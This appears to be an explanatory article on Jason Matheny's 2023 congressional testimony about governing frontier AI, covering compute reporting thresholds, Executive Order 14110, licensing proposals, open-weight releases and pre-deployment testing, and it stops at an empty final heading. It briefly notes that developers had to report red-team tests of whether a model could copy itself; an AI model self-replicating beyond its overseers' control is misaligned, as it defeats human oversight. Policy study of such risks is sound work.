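# Jason Matheny's 2023 testimony to Congress on governing frontier AI

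## The 2023 hearings and what Matheny asked for

Jason Matheny was president and chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, when he testified to four panels of the US Congress between February and June 2023. He warned that advanced artificial intelligence could help people build cyber and biological weapons. By April he was asking the government to oversee the largest AI models and the chips used to train them. Some of his proposals resemble parts of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed that October, though this does not show that his testimony influenced the order.

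Before he testified, Matheny had directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops technology for the US intelligence agencies, and had sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in its 2019 defence authorisation act. At the Senate Homeland Security Committee's March hearing, printed as *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Senator Gary Peters noted that Matheny was also the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and had led White House policy on technology and national security. RAND ran four federally funded research centres at the time, one for the Department of Homeland Security and three for the Department of Defense, so two of the four panels were hearing from the head of a contractor to departments they oversee. Matheny wrote in his testimony that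 the opinions were his own and not RAND's.

Congress was in a hurry to act on AI that spring. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and members of both parties worried that China would overtake the United States. They also did not want to repeat their experience with the internet. Senator Joe Manchin complained in April that Congress was still arguing about Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Peters feared that AI was moving too fast for the usual practice of waiting for problems and then regulating.

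The proposals use a few technical terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time; in 2023 Matheny mostly said "large AI models" or "foundation models". Developers train such a model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. The total number of operations, written as a power of ten, is the training compute. Training produces a set of learned numbers, the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, which is why theft matters and why people argue about open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download (speakers at the 2023 hearings usually called this "open source").

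Lawmakers who want to single out the largest models can set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute or computing capacity above which a legal duty applies. That duty could be reporting, which requires the developer to tell the government what it is doing, or model licensing, which requires it to get permission first. At the House Science Committee's June hearing, Representative Zoe Lofgren made much the same distinction between "registration" and licensing, and doubted that Congress knew enough to create a licensing regime, according to the printed record, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

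### The four appearances

| Date (2023) | Panel | Chair | Other witnesses | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | House Intelligence Committee, open panel | Mike Turner | Frederick Kempe (Atlantic Council), John Walters (Hudson Institute), Richard Haass (Council on Foreign Relations), Amy Zegart (Hoover Institution) | Six actions for the intelligence agencies, mostly to watch foreign work on AI and synthetic biology |
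| 8 March | Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee | Gary Peters | Alexandra Reeve Givens (Center for Democracy and Technology), Suresh Venkatasubramanian (Brown University) | Eight actions, among them to consider a regulatory framework and the tracking of AI hardware |
| 19 April | Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity | Joe Manchin | Shyam Sankar (Palantir), Josh Lospinoso (Shift5) | Four sets of actions, among them chip export controls, compulsory reports and checks on cloud customers |
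| 22 June | House Science, Space, and Technology Committee | Frank Lucas | Shahin Farshchi (Lux Capital), Clement Delangue (Hugging Face), Rumman Chowdhury (Harvard), Dewey Murdick (CSET) | Five actions: safety research, prizes, tests of large models, money for standards work, and compulsory reports with customer checks |

The February session had little to do with regulation. The House Intelligence Committee's notice, *Chairman Mike Turner to Hold Open Panel* (2023), described it as a discussion with think-tank leaders about the intelligence agencies and the committee's own reform. Matheny's remarks, published as *RAND President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* (2023), focused on AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms and viruses. He proposed six actions, none of which would have put a duty on an American AI developer. Among them, the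 agencies would collect more on foreign laboratories and firms, bring in hundreds of outside scientists with security clearances, and share what they learned with allies.

In March, Senator Ron Johnson, standing in as the senior Republican, objected that Peters would not let the psychologist Jordan Peterson testify by video, and announced that no Republicans would attend. Matheny took questions only from Democrats and Kyrsten Sinema, a former Democrat who had become an independent. The April hearing was bipartisan, and Manchin asked the three witnesses to send ideas for legislation within 30 to 60 days, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

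The last hearing took place on Thursday 22 June, but two sources wrongly give the month as July. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, posted on Tech Policy Press on 25 June, dated it "Thursday, July 22", although 22 July 2023 was a Saturday. Chowdhury (2023) gave the same wrong month in *Submitted Written Testimony for Full Committee Hearing*.

### Why he wanted the government involved

Matheny gave the same four reasons, in almost the same words, in February, March and April. The organisations driving AI are commercial and often outside the government's national security arrangements. The technology moves faster than policy. The people who can assess it work mostly in the private sector, and national security agencies have rarely used them. AI also lacks the "conventional intelligence signatures" that would let an analyst tell harmless use from malicious use. In March he added that it was hard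 to say with certainty who was responsible for an attack.

The last of these reasons probably best explains the requests that followed. A data centre that trains a model for drug discovery looks much like one that trains a model for designing pathogens, but chips are physical objects that somebody can count. Matheny did not make this argument explicitly, but it fits his repeated focus on hardware, which began in March when he raised the idea of tracking where high-performance computers go and what people use them for. The first reason is relevant to federal contracts. AI firms may be outside the security system, but many of the cloud companies that rent them computing power also sell to the government. He told the House Science Committee that conditions in those contracts might be one of the strongest points of control.

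Matheny told Senator Maggie Hassan that models which write computer code could give many more people the offensive cyber capabilities that only states then had. He told Peters that the most virulent or transmissible pathogens are made by people, not found in nature, and that AI could speed up making them. In April he said the most likely route to misuse was an adversary stealing a model from the United States or building one with American chips and chipmaking equipment.

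If that is right, American law can address much of the problem at its source. The argument is good as long as the United States stays ahead. Its weakness, as Lospinoso pointed out while testifying beside him, is that guarding models works only temporarily, because the knowledge behind them gets out in academic papers and theses.

Matheny did not want to stop AI development. Senator Mike Rounds asked him about a recent open letter in which AI experts and industry leaders called for a pause. Matheny answered that a verifiable international agreement would be "close to impossible", and that it was unclear how democracies would use the time. The strongest argument he saw for a pause was that American laboratories needed to fix their cybersecurity.

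When Peters asked how close human-like AI was, Matheny said he did not know, but he thought standards with outside audits and control over where large amounts of computing go made sense regardless. Venkatasubramanian told Peters that the committee would do better to spend its time on harms already happening, such as people going to jail because of a software error, and that rules written for those harms would carry over to stronger systems. Givens said much the same. All three witnesses wanted rules of some kind and disagreed mainly about priorities.

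In June, speaking to a committee responsible for science and innovation, Matheny left the four reasons out of his opening remarks and based his argument on market leadership instead. He said a serious AI accident or misuse could "dissolve our lead", much as nuclear accidents had set back public acceptance of nuclear power. In aviation and pharmaceuticals, he said, government standards and testing had made products safer, customers had come to trust them, and American firms had led the market.

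He offered no figures for this, and the nuclear comparison supports only half of it. An accident can turn the public against a technology. But the United States already licensed commercial reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so oversight can fail to prevent the kind of accident he warned about.

Lucas then asked whether the government should regulate particular uses of AI, as it does when it sets benchmarks for self-driving cars, or restrict development more broadly. Matheny replied that with the largest models "we may not know enough in advance to specify the use cases", so somebody has to test the model itself. Delangue, whose company hosts open-weight models, took the opposite view. He compared AI to ordinary software, which governments regulate only in the specific fields where people use it. Delangue's approach is simpler and burdens fewer people if regulators can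 list the dangerous uses beforehand. Matheny's argument depends on the premise that they can't, and he has some reason to think so because a general-purpose model can do so many things.

### From "consider" to numbers

Matheny's requests became firmer over six weeks. In his March statement, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), he advised agencies to "consider" creating a regulatory framework, informed by an evaluation of risks and benefits to national security, civil liberties and competitiveness. He used the same word for tracking AI hardware. He was firmer about familiar measures: better cyber defence, international standards, safety requirements in federal purchases and more money for biodefence.

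By 19 April, Matheny was no longer hedging. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), his written statement for the Armed Services subcommittee, he urged the Department of Defense to use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. The 1950 law lets the president direct industry and demand information from it for national defence. His example figures were more than 1,000 AI chips, 10^27 "bit operations" and 100 billion parameters.

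He also wanted strong export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them. Export controls forbid the sale of listed goods abroad or require a government licence for it. He asked for know-your-customer screening, in which a seller checks who a customer is and what the purchase is for. In June he repeated the reporting request aloud, this time with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

Matheny's recommendations differed between hearings partly because of the audience. He addressed the March list to national security organisations, including the Department of Homeland Security, and the April list to the Pentagon, which can attach conditions to its large contracts. In June he kept to actions within the Science Committee's jurisdiction. He did not name the Defense Production Act or export controls, and he widened his proposal for customer screening from defence contracts to federal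 contracts in general.

In June he added proposals that a science committee could act on. He repeated the two research "moonshots" he had proposed in April, controls built into AI chips and general methods for testing AI systems before deployment, and added a third, on designing AI agents that keep to a set of values in all situations. He also asked for prize challenges that pay only for results, risk assessments before anyone trains a very large model, and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm) before release. The omissions from his June testimony don't show that he had changed his mind.

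| Request | 8 March | 19 April | 22 June, as spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking or reports of large computing hardware | Written and spoken, to "consider" | Written and spoken | Yes |
| Reports of training runs and trained models | No | Written and spoken | Yes |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | No | Written and spoken | Yes |
| Export controls on AI chips | Spoken only, in general terms | Written and spoken | No |
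| Limits on open release of the largest models | Spoken only | Spoken only | Yes |
| Licences for AI models | No | Spoken only | No |
| DNA synthesis screening | No | No | No |

Matheny made neither of the requests in the last two rows in his texts for February, March and April, or in his opening remarks in June, though people often credit the testimony with both. The word "licensing" in his April statement may have misled some readers. It refers there to his proposal that the government license harmless uses of chips that it could slow down remotely.

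Matheny called for licensing AI models in a spoken answer at the April hearing. Manchin had asked the witnesses what Congress should learn from its handling of the internet, and Matheny replied that the country needed "a licensing regime" for the models and the computing power behind them. He returned to the idea in his last words of the hearing, when Rounds had asked only for a plain explanation of how AI differs from an autopilot, so the first answer was hardly a slip, though improvised remarks are weaker evidence of a settled position than a prepared text. In June, Lofgren asked the whole panel about the choice between licensing and registration. Chowdhury answered, but Matheny did not.

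Matheny did not raise DNA synthesis screening (checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA for dangerous sequences, and checking the customers who place them) aloud in March, April or June. The closest he came was his March request for more investment in biosecurity and biodefence. If he put it to one of these panels in writing, it would probably be in June, either in his full statement, which RAND published as *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023, CT-A2824-1), or in his answers to members' follow-up questions, which begin on page 86 of the printed record.

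Jeff Alstott, Matheny's colleague at RAND, testified to Congress on 19 September 2023 and proposed six actions, which he presented as building on Matheny's testimony. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 just under six weeks later.

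## Reporting large training runs and computing clusters

Of all Matheny's proposals, the reporting duty came closest to what the White House ordered. It was federal policy for just under fifteen months.

### Three thresholds

In April, Matheny suggested reporting thresholds of 1,000 AI chips for a cluster, 10^27 "bit operations" for a training run and 100 billion parameters (the individual weights) for a trained model. Companies would have to report the "development or distribution" of anything larger. Read literally, "distribution" extends the requirement to firms that sell a large cluster or post a large model's weights online, as well as those that build one.

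In his written statement for June, Matheny kept the chip and parameter figures but changed the other to 10^26 operations. He did not explain the change. Of the three figures, he read only this one aloud.

Matheny's April and June thresholds use different units, so the June figure is not the tenfold cut it appears to be. April's threshold was in bit operations, which act on single binary digits, while AI chips multiply and add numbers that are often 16 bits long. If one such calculation counts as 16 bit operations, April's threshold equals about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations, and Matheny raised it slightly in June. Counting every logical step inside a multiplication would make April's threshold lower still.

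The three thresholds also catch very different things. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training text. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and train it on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^11 parameters × 2 × 10^12 tokens = 1.2 × 10^24 operations

That is about one-eightieth of the June threshold, so the developer would have to report only the finished model, not the training run that produced it.

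A cluster of 1,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that rate, performs 4 × 10^17 useful operations a second. It could train the model above in about five weeks, but it would need about eight years to reach 10^26 operations. Reaching that total in 100 days would require roughly 29,000 such chips.

Matheny's reporting threshold for chips would have covered many owners whose clusters could not come near his training threshold. This makes more sense for tracking where hardware is, since owners can add chips or link clusters together, than for watching only the largest developers. That September, his colleague Alstott (2023) raised the chip threshold to 10,000 in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*. Alstott set the threshold for security duties and outside assessment at 10^26 operations, described as several times more than any previous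 AI system had used.

### What the executive order required

Biden's order relied on the same law that Matheny had named in April. Section 4.2, which appears in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports under the Defense Production Act. It set these thresholds until the department wrote its own:

| | Computing cluster | Training run | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
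| Matheny, April 2023 | More than 1,000 chips | More than 10^27 bit operations | More than 100 billion parameters |
| Matheny, June 2023 | More than 1,000 chips | More than 10^26 operations | More than 100 billion parameters |
| Alstott, September 2023 | More than 10,000 chips | More than 10^26 operations, for security and assessment | None |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10^20 operations a second, in one data centre with fast networking | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None |

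If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, the order's reporting threshold for clusters is about 100,000 chips, a hundred times Matheny's figure. At 40% utilization, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations, the order's threshold for training runs, in 29 days. Anyone who owns a reportable cluster under the order can therefore carry out a reportable run, which is not true under Matheny's thresholds.

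The parameter count remained only in the definition of "dual-use foundation models", the models the reporting duty covered. Among other things, these had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general one, and neither of Matheny's statements contains an equivalent.

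The order also required developers to describe how they protected the training process from attack, who held the model weights, and how the weights were guarded. Developers had to report their red-teaming results, including tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

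### RAND's part in drafting it

Senator Ted Cruz thought the resemblance to RAND's proposals was not a coincidence. Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024 to demand an explanation. His letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) relies heavily on a December 2023 Politico article.

According to Cruz, Politico reported that a senior information scientist and others at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked on section 4 in particular. (Alstott held that title when he testified.) Cruz also wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order, and that a RAND spokesperson later described that help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Both descriptions can be true, since initial recommendations can run to many pages. How much of RAND's wording ended up in the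 order can't be determined without the drafts.

Cruz added that the order captured all six recommendations in Alstott's testimony, which overstates the match. Alstott wanted developers of frontier models to maintain proper security, but Section 4.2 required them to describe the security they had. He also wanted independent assessments, with the option of holding back unsafe models, while the order required companies to report the results of their own tests.

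Cruz also complained about RAND's funding. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, and he put it towards a technology policy training programme and a research fund. A further $10.5 million followed in October 2023, the month of the order, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. The two gifts add up to the $16 million that Cruz cited.

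He described Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. That is wrong, though Open Philanthropy does have a connection to Anthropic. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, as the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported. In 2025 he transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity, and Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Matheny was also connected to Anthropic, as one of the five members of the trust that oversees it, according to Cruz's letter, which cites the company's September 2023 announcement.

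The gifts and the investment are documented, but the claim that the money shaped the order is a weak inference. Matheny raised the tracking of AI hardware in March 2023, a month before the first of these gifts. However, his relationship with Open Philanthropy was older, since it had given $97 million between 2019 and 2021 to CSET, the Georgetown centre he founded. The Washington Examiner itself noted that donors often choose people who already agree with them. The money more likely let RAND put more people to work on a policy Matheny already favoured.

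The similarities also don't show that the testimony persuaded the White House. The shared reliance on the Defense Production Act is fairly distinctive. The shared 10^26 threshold is less so, because anyone might choose that round number to set a threshold just above the models of 2023. RAND had more direct ways to reach the White House than a congressional hearing. Matheny worked at the White House until June 2022 and, according to the Examiner, brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to help craft AI policy. Alstott had worked there too. If RAND did supply drafts, the hearings are good evidence of what it wanted, but they reveal little about how the White House came to adopt it.

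### Is compute the right trigger?

Computing thresholds themselves also drew criticism from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, in Omaar's (2024) *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*.

The general argument against compute thresholds is that training compute measures how much work went into a model, while the risk depends on what the model can do. Better algorithms produce the same ability with fewer operations, and a small model can learn from the outputs of a large one. A specialised model may be dangerous at a fraction of the size. The order's drafters evidently accepted this, since they set a lower threshold for models trained on biological data. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper.

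The best argument for reporting compute is that it can be done before training starts. A developer already knows roughly how much compute it will use, and an official can check the figure against the hardware without inspecting the model. Nobody can test for dangerous abilities until there is something to test. Alstott argued that oversight has to begin with the hardware because a model's spread essentially cannot be stopped once a developer publishes it in full online.

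This reply seems good enough for a reporting requirement. If the threshold covers a harmless model, the developer has to file some paperwork, whereas the same mistake under a licensing regime could stop a useful product. But the reply doesn't address dangerous models that fall below the threshold, so somebody has to keep revising the threshold, as the order told Commerce to do.

### One survey and a draft rule

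On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. The bureau described the survey in the Federal Register (2024) when it proposed a permanent rule on 11 September 2024.

The draft would have required a company to notify the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any computing cluster above 10^20 operations a second, that it had under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting. The bureau promised to keep the answers confidential.

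The draft also defined "training" to include later fine-tuning, and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as the rule of thumb above does. It no longer required a cluster to be in a single data centre, which would have closed an obvious loophole, but it raised the networking speed that defined a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits a second. It left models trained mainly on biological data for a separate survey.

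Because the Defense Production Act is about supplying the national defence, the bureau had to explain why the act covered AI models. It argued that makers of weapons, surveillance equipment and security software would build these models into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were available, reliable and secure. This argument supports reporting on cybersecurity reasonably well, but it is less convincing for tests of whether a model can copy itself, which the bureau justified by the need to prepare the defence industry for enemies who misuse AI.

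The reporting burden would have been small. The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Two days later, Cruz wrote that the order let officials monitor every company developing, or even considering developing, an AI model.

The bureau assessed that "all or virtually all models in use" at the time were below the 10^26 threshold, but it expected more companies to cross it as the technology advanced. The reports would also have provided an official count of models above the threshold. Without them, outsiders have to estimate training compute from whatever developers choose to disclose.

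The rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2024, when the legal database AGORA collected the text for its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he ordered his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025). His administration said that Biden had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

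For most of the order that is a matter of opinion, but it is hard to reconcile with the reporting rule's 15 companies and 5,000 hours, unless one thinks the main burden was having to reveal trade secrets or the prospect of stricter rules. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but did not by itself remove the power to do so, since the bureau traced its authority under the Act to an older order, Executive Order 13603.

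### Voluntary review and state laws

The Trump administration later took a different approach to frontier models in Executive Order 14409, which the president signed on 2 June 2026. The order asks developers to voluntarily let the government examine new systems for up to 30 days before they share them with other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that this leaves gaps if major developers decline.

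The 2026 order also drops compute as the trigger. Agencies are instead to use classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which models the order covers. This addresses the complaint that compute is a poor proxy for risk, but it loses the early warning that a compute trigger provides. The order does not restore the compulsory reports on training runs and clusters.

Mandatory requirements now come from the states. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compared laws in California, New York and Illinois, which focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

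California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's order. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires critical safety incidents to be reported within 15 days.

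New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). It covers developers above the same revenue figure and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The state has already opened registration for these developers.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

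These state laws overlap only partly with Matheny's proposal, even though they use the same number. He wanted the government to know about large clusters and training runs whether or not anything had gone wrong. The state laws mostly require developers to explain their precautions and report accidents. The public learns more this way than it would have from confidential federal filings, but the laws do not create the register of hardware and training runs that he had in mind.

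The federal government may still override these state laws. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), aimed at state AI laws that conflict with his policy. Section 6 tells the head of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state laws, but the instruction does not itself displace any (vLex, *Executive Order No. 14365. Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*).

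Congress could do so directly. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would suspend state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft followed in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Senate draft would also override state AI laws, but would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, a much stronger power than the right to receive a report.

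## Licensing, testing and securing the models

Matheny also wanted the government to have stronger powers than receiving reports. At the April hearing he called for licences, and in June he asked for compulsory tests. Both times he asked for contract terms that would make developers guard their models against theft.

### What a licence would have covered

The licensing regime Matheny proposed to Manchin would also have covered the trained models that some developers were giving away. He wanted the government to be able to ban the free worldwide sharing of tools "above a certain size with a certain level of capability", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript. Developers would have had to guarantee the security of such tools before deploying them.

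The rule would therefore have covered only models that were both large and capable. Matheny gave no figure for size or capability, and did not say which agency would issue the licences or what an applicant would have to prove.

In his closing remark, Matheny described a different kind of licence, comparing AI models to co-pilots in training that should get "a pilot's license" at the end. Pilots get their licence after training and testing, so a similar rule would let a developer train any model and would block only its release. That would do little about theft, which he had raised in his answer to Manchin, because thieves can steal a model before its release.

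Between these two remarks, Senator Eric Schmitt asked what the government could do to reduce the risks. In one sentence, Matheny repeated his request for mandatory reporting and spoke of preventing the open release of models that adversaries could misuse. He did not explain what would give the government the power to forbid publication, which is very different from the power to collect information.

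Nobody at the April hearing objected to Matheny's request. Sankar said he would welcome regulation, though he thought the Pentagon would learn most by using AI and trying to break it. Lospinoso regretted that regulation was necessary but doubted that technical controls alone would prevent misuse. The trade publication FCW covered the request in *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn*.

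### Licences or a register

In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate panel to license the most capable models. Licensing met more resistance in June, when Lofgren told the House Science Committee that she found it "very daunting" because even the people who build large models do not fully understand them. She preferred a register, which would let outside auditors examine the models.

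Lofgren's point is strong, because an official has to judge that a model is safe enough to license it but only has to know that it exists to register it. But she also wanted registration to help the government prevent harm. If an auditor finds a serious danger, somebody needs the power to act on it, and the power to stop a registered model is much of what a licence provides.

Chowdhury warned that onerous licensing would stop students from experimenting with models for fun, and suggested that the requirement might depend on how many people use a product. This hardly conflicts with what Matheny wanted, since high-school students don't train the world's largest models. But her test would miss his main worry, because a model on a company's servers can be stolen even if it has no users.

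Murdick said that if Congress wanted to license AI software, it would probably have to update the powers of existing agencies and might need to create a new one. CSET, which he directed, later recalled this advice when it analysed the first detailed licensing proposal in the Senate.

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

That proposal came from Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led the Senate Judiciary Committee's panel on privacy and technology. Blumenthal was already presenting a licensing regime as common ground in July 2023, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The senators announced their framework on 8 September.

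The licensing proposal, according to the text from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The body would also have had the power to audit applicants.

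The senators used both "register" and "licensing" but, unlike Lofgren, did not distinguish between them. Their outline left open whether the body could refuse a company that had all four programmes in place but had built a dangerous model. It also applied to more systems than Matheny's idea, because a facial recognition system can be quite small.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, backed the framework at a hearing on 12 September. In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (2023), he called legislation critical to effective oversight. He told the senators to require licences for advanced models and high-risk uses (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2025). He compared this to a driving licence, saying a developer could not offer a model "until you pass through that gate" (Quartz, *US lawmakers want regulations for high risk AI models*, 2023).

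William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, accepted stricter licensing for AI services in high-risk sectors but was more sceptical about controlling the technology itself. He said that no country or company controls a chokepoint in AI development, and that other nations would build their own systems with or without American parts. Dally had a commercial interest in the question because Nvidia sold chips abroad, but a US licence cannot bind a developer that works entirely outside US jurisdiction.

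Support for licensing from companies like Microsoft also made people suspicious. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified alongside Altman in May, warned of rules that look strict while "we just keep out the little players". Lawyers, audits and months of waiting cost a start-up a much larger share of its revenue than they cost a large company. In June, Farshchi, who invests in start-ups, feared that a few companies could come to control AI computing as Standard Oil had controlled oil, but he did not argue that licensing would shut out small companies.

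The strength of the charge depends on the threshold. Farshchi put the cost of training the most advanced models at more than $100 million, and a company that can spend that much can afford a licence application. If the rule covers only such models, the price of computing has already excluded most small firms. The charge is stronger if the threshold is set at GPT-4, the senators' example, because models of that ability soon became much cheaper to build and the rule would by now reach well beyond the leading companies.

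### What became of licensing

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, urged lawmakers to write the licensing of models like GPT-4 into law, but they did not. The framework was still only a proposal in the September 2024 copy on which AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) is based.

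Another group of senators made a proposal closer to Matheny's priorities in 2024. Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King called for federal oversight of the hardware, development and deployment of only the largest models. Developers would have had to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Reed's office.

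Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers of advanced AI would have to send information to the Department of Energy and could not deploy a new model until they had met the programme's requirements, according to ARI's *Sen Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. (ARI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, is an advocacy group that supported the bill.)

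This resembles the pilot's licence more than the wider regime that Matheny described to Manchin, and it has the same gap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI could threaten everyone, pointed out that the bill requires no disclosure before a company trains a model or uses it internally. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI nevertheless welcomed the bill as a first step.

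None of these proposals became law. As of December 2026, developers in the United States do not need a licence to train or release a model. The federal government came closest with a January 2025 export rule that would have required a licence to send the weights of the largest closed models to many countries. The rule exempted open-weight models, whose release Matheny had wanted to limit. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

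### Releasing the weights

In April, Matheny had spoken of preventing the open release of some models, but by June he had softened his position. When Representative Brian Babin asked him how to balance open research with national security, he asked only that developers put the largest models through red teaming and evaluation before publishing them. His reason was that "we're unable to take it back".

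A developer can change or switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but once people have downloaded the weights, it can't do either to their copies. Nor can it recall those copies, as a carmaker can recall a car. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online. Meta had meant to share the model only with approved researchers, but copies spread within days.

Delangue replied that secrecy slows the United States more than it slows China. He argued that America led in AI because its researchers had published their work, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. He thought openness also had safety benefits because outsiders can examine open models for bias. His company's platform hosted more than 200,000 open models at the time.

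Representative Ted Lieu, who generally supports open source, wasn't satisfied. He asked how the United States could stay ahead if its competitors could copy everything, and how companies would make money. Delangue again pointed to the published research.

But the transformer paper gave other researchers an idea that they still had to spend money and effort to use, whereas a model's weights give them the finished product. Delangue's evidence supports open research. Most of the 200,000 models on his platform were small or specialised, however, so it has little bearing on whether Meta or anyone else should publish one of the largest models without testing it first. Matheny's June request would have affected very little of the open research or the sharing of smaller models.

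Delangue's stronger argument is about competition. A US rule could delay American open-weight models while Chinese developers kept releasing theirs, as DeepSeek did with R1 in January 2025. The rule would still keep the most dangerous American models out of circulation, but that would help only until someone else published an equally capable model.

The Biden and Trump administrations both took positions closer to Delangue's. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting open weights at that time and recommended that the government monitor the risks. President Trump's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 went further and encouraged developers to release open models.

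### Testing before training and release

In June, Matheny asked for testing in two stages. Before training, a developer would assess the risks of its planned model. With no model yet to test, it would have to reason from the planned amount of computing, the training data and the behaviour of earlier models. After training and before deployment, it would run safety evaluations and red-team tests on the model. In his written statement, Matheny asked this of "U.S. AI efforts" and set no size limit, but when he spoke he asked it only for large or very large models.

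Representative Jay Obernolte pressed him on what such tests would measure. Matheny answered that people trust an engineered system, such as a seatbelt or antilock brakes, when it behaves as predicted and stays safe and reliable in many conditions. Obernolte agreed that engineers could quantify those properties, though he disliked the word "trustworthy" because it made software sound human.

Testing a model is harder than the seatbelt comparison makes it look. A seatbelt has one purpose, and engineers know what a crash does to it. The difficulty Matheny raised with Lucas about regulating uses also applies to testing. If nobody knows all the dangerous uses, the tests may miss some, and a model that passes may still be dangerous.

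Matheny evidently knew this, because he also asked for research into general methods of evaluation. Testing can still catch dangers that people have thought of, such as help with biological weapons, and it gives officials evidence they would otherwise lack. But it is a weaker basis for certifying a model as safe, which a licence based on tests would have to do. Lucas's alternative, regulating uses, would miss people who want to build weapons, because they would not ask a regulator for permission.

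### The federal-contract lever

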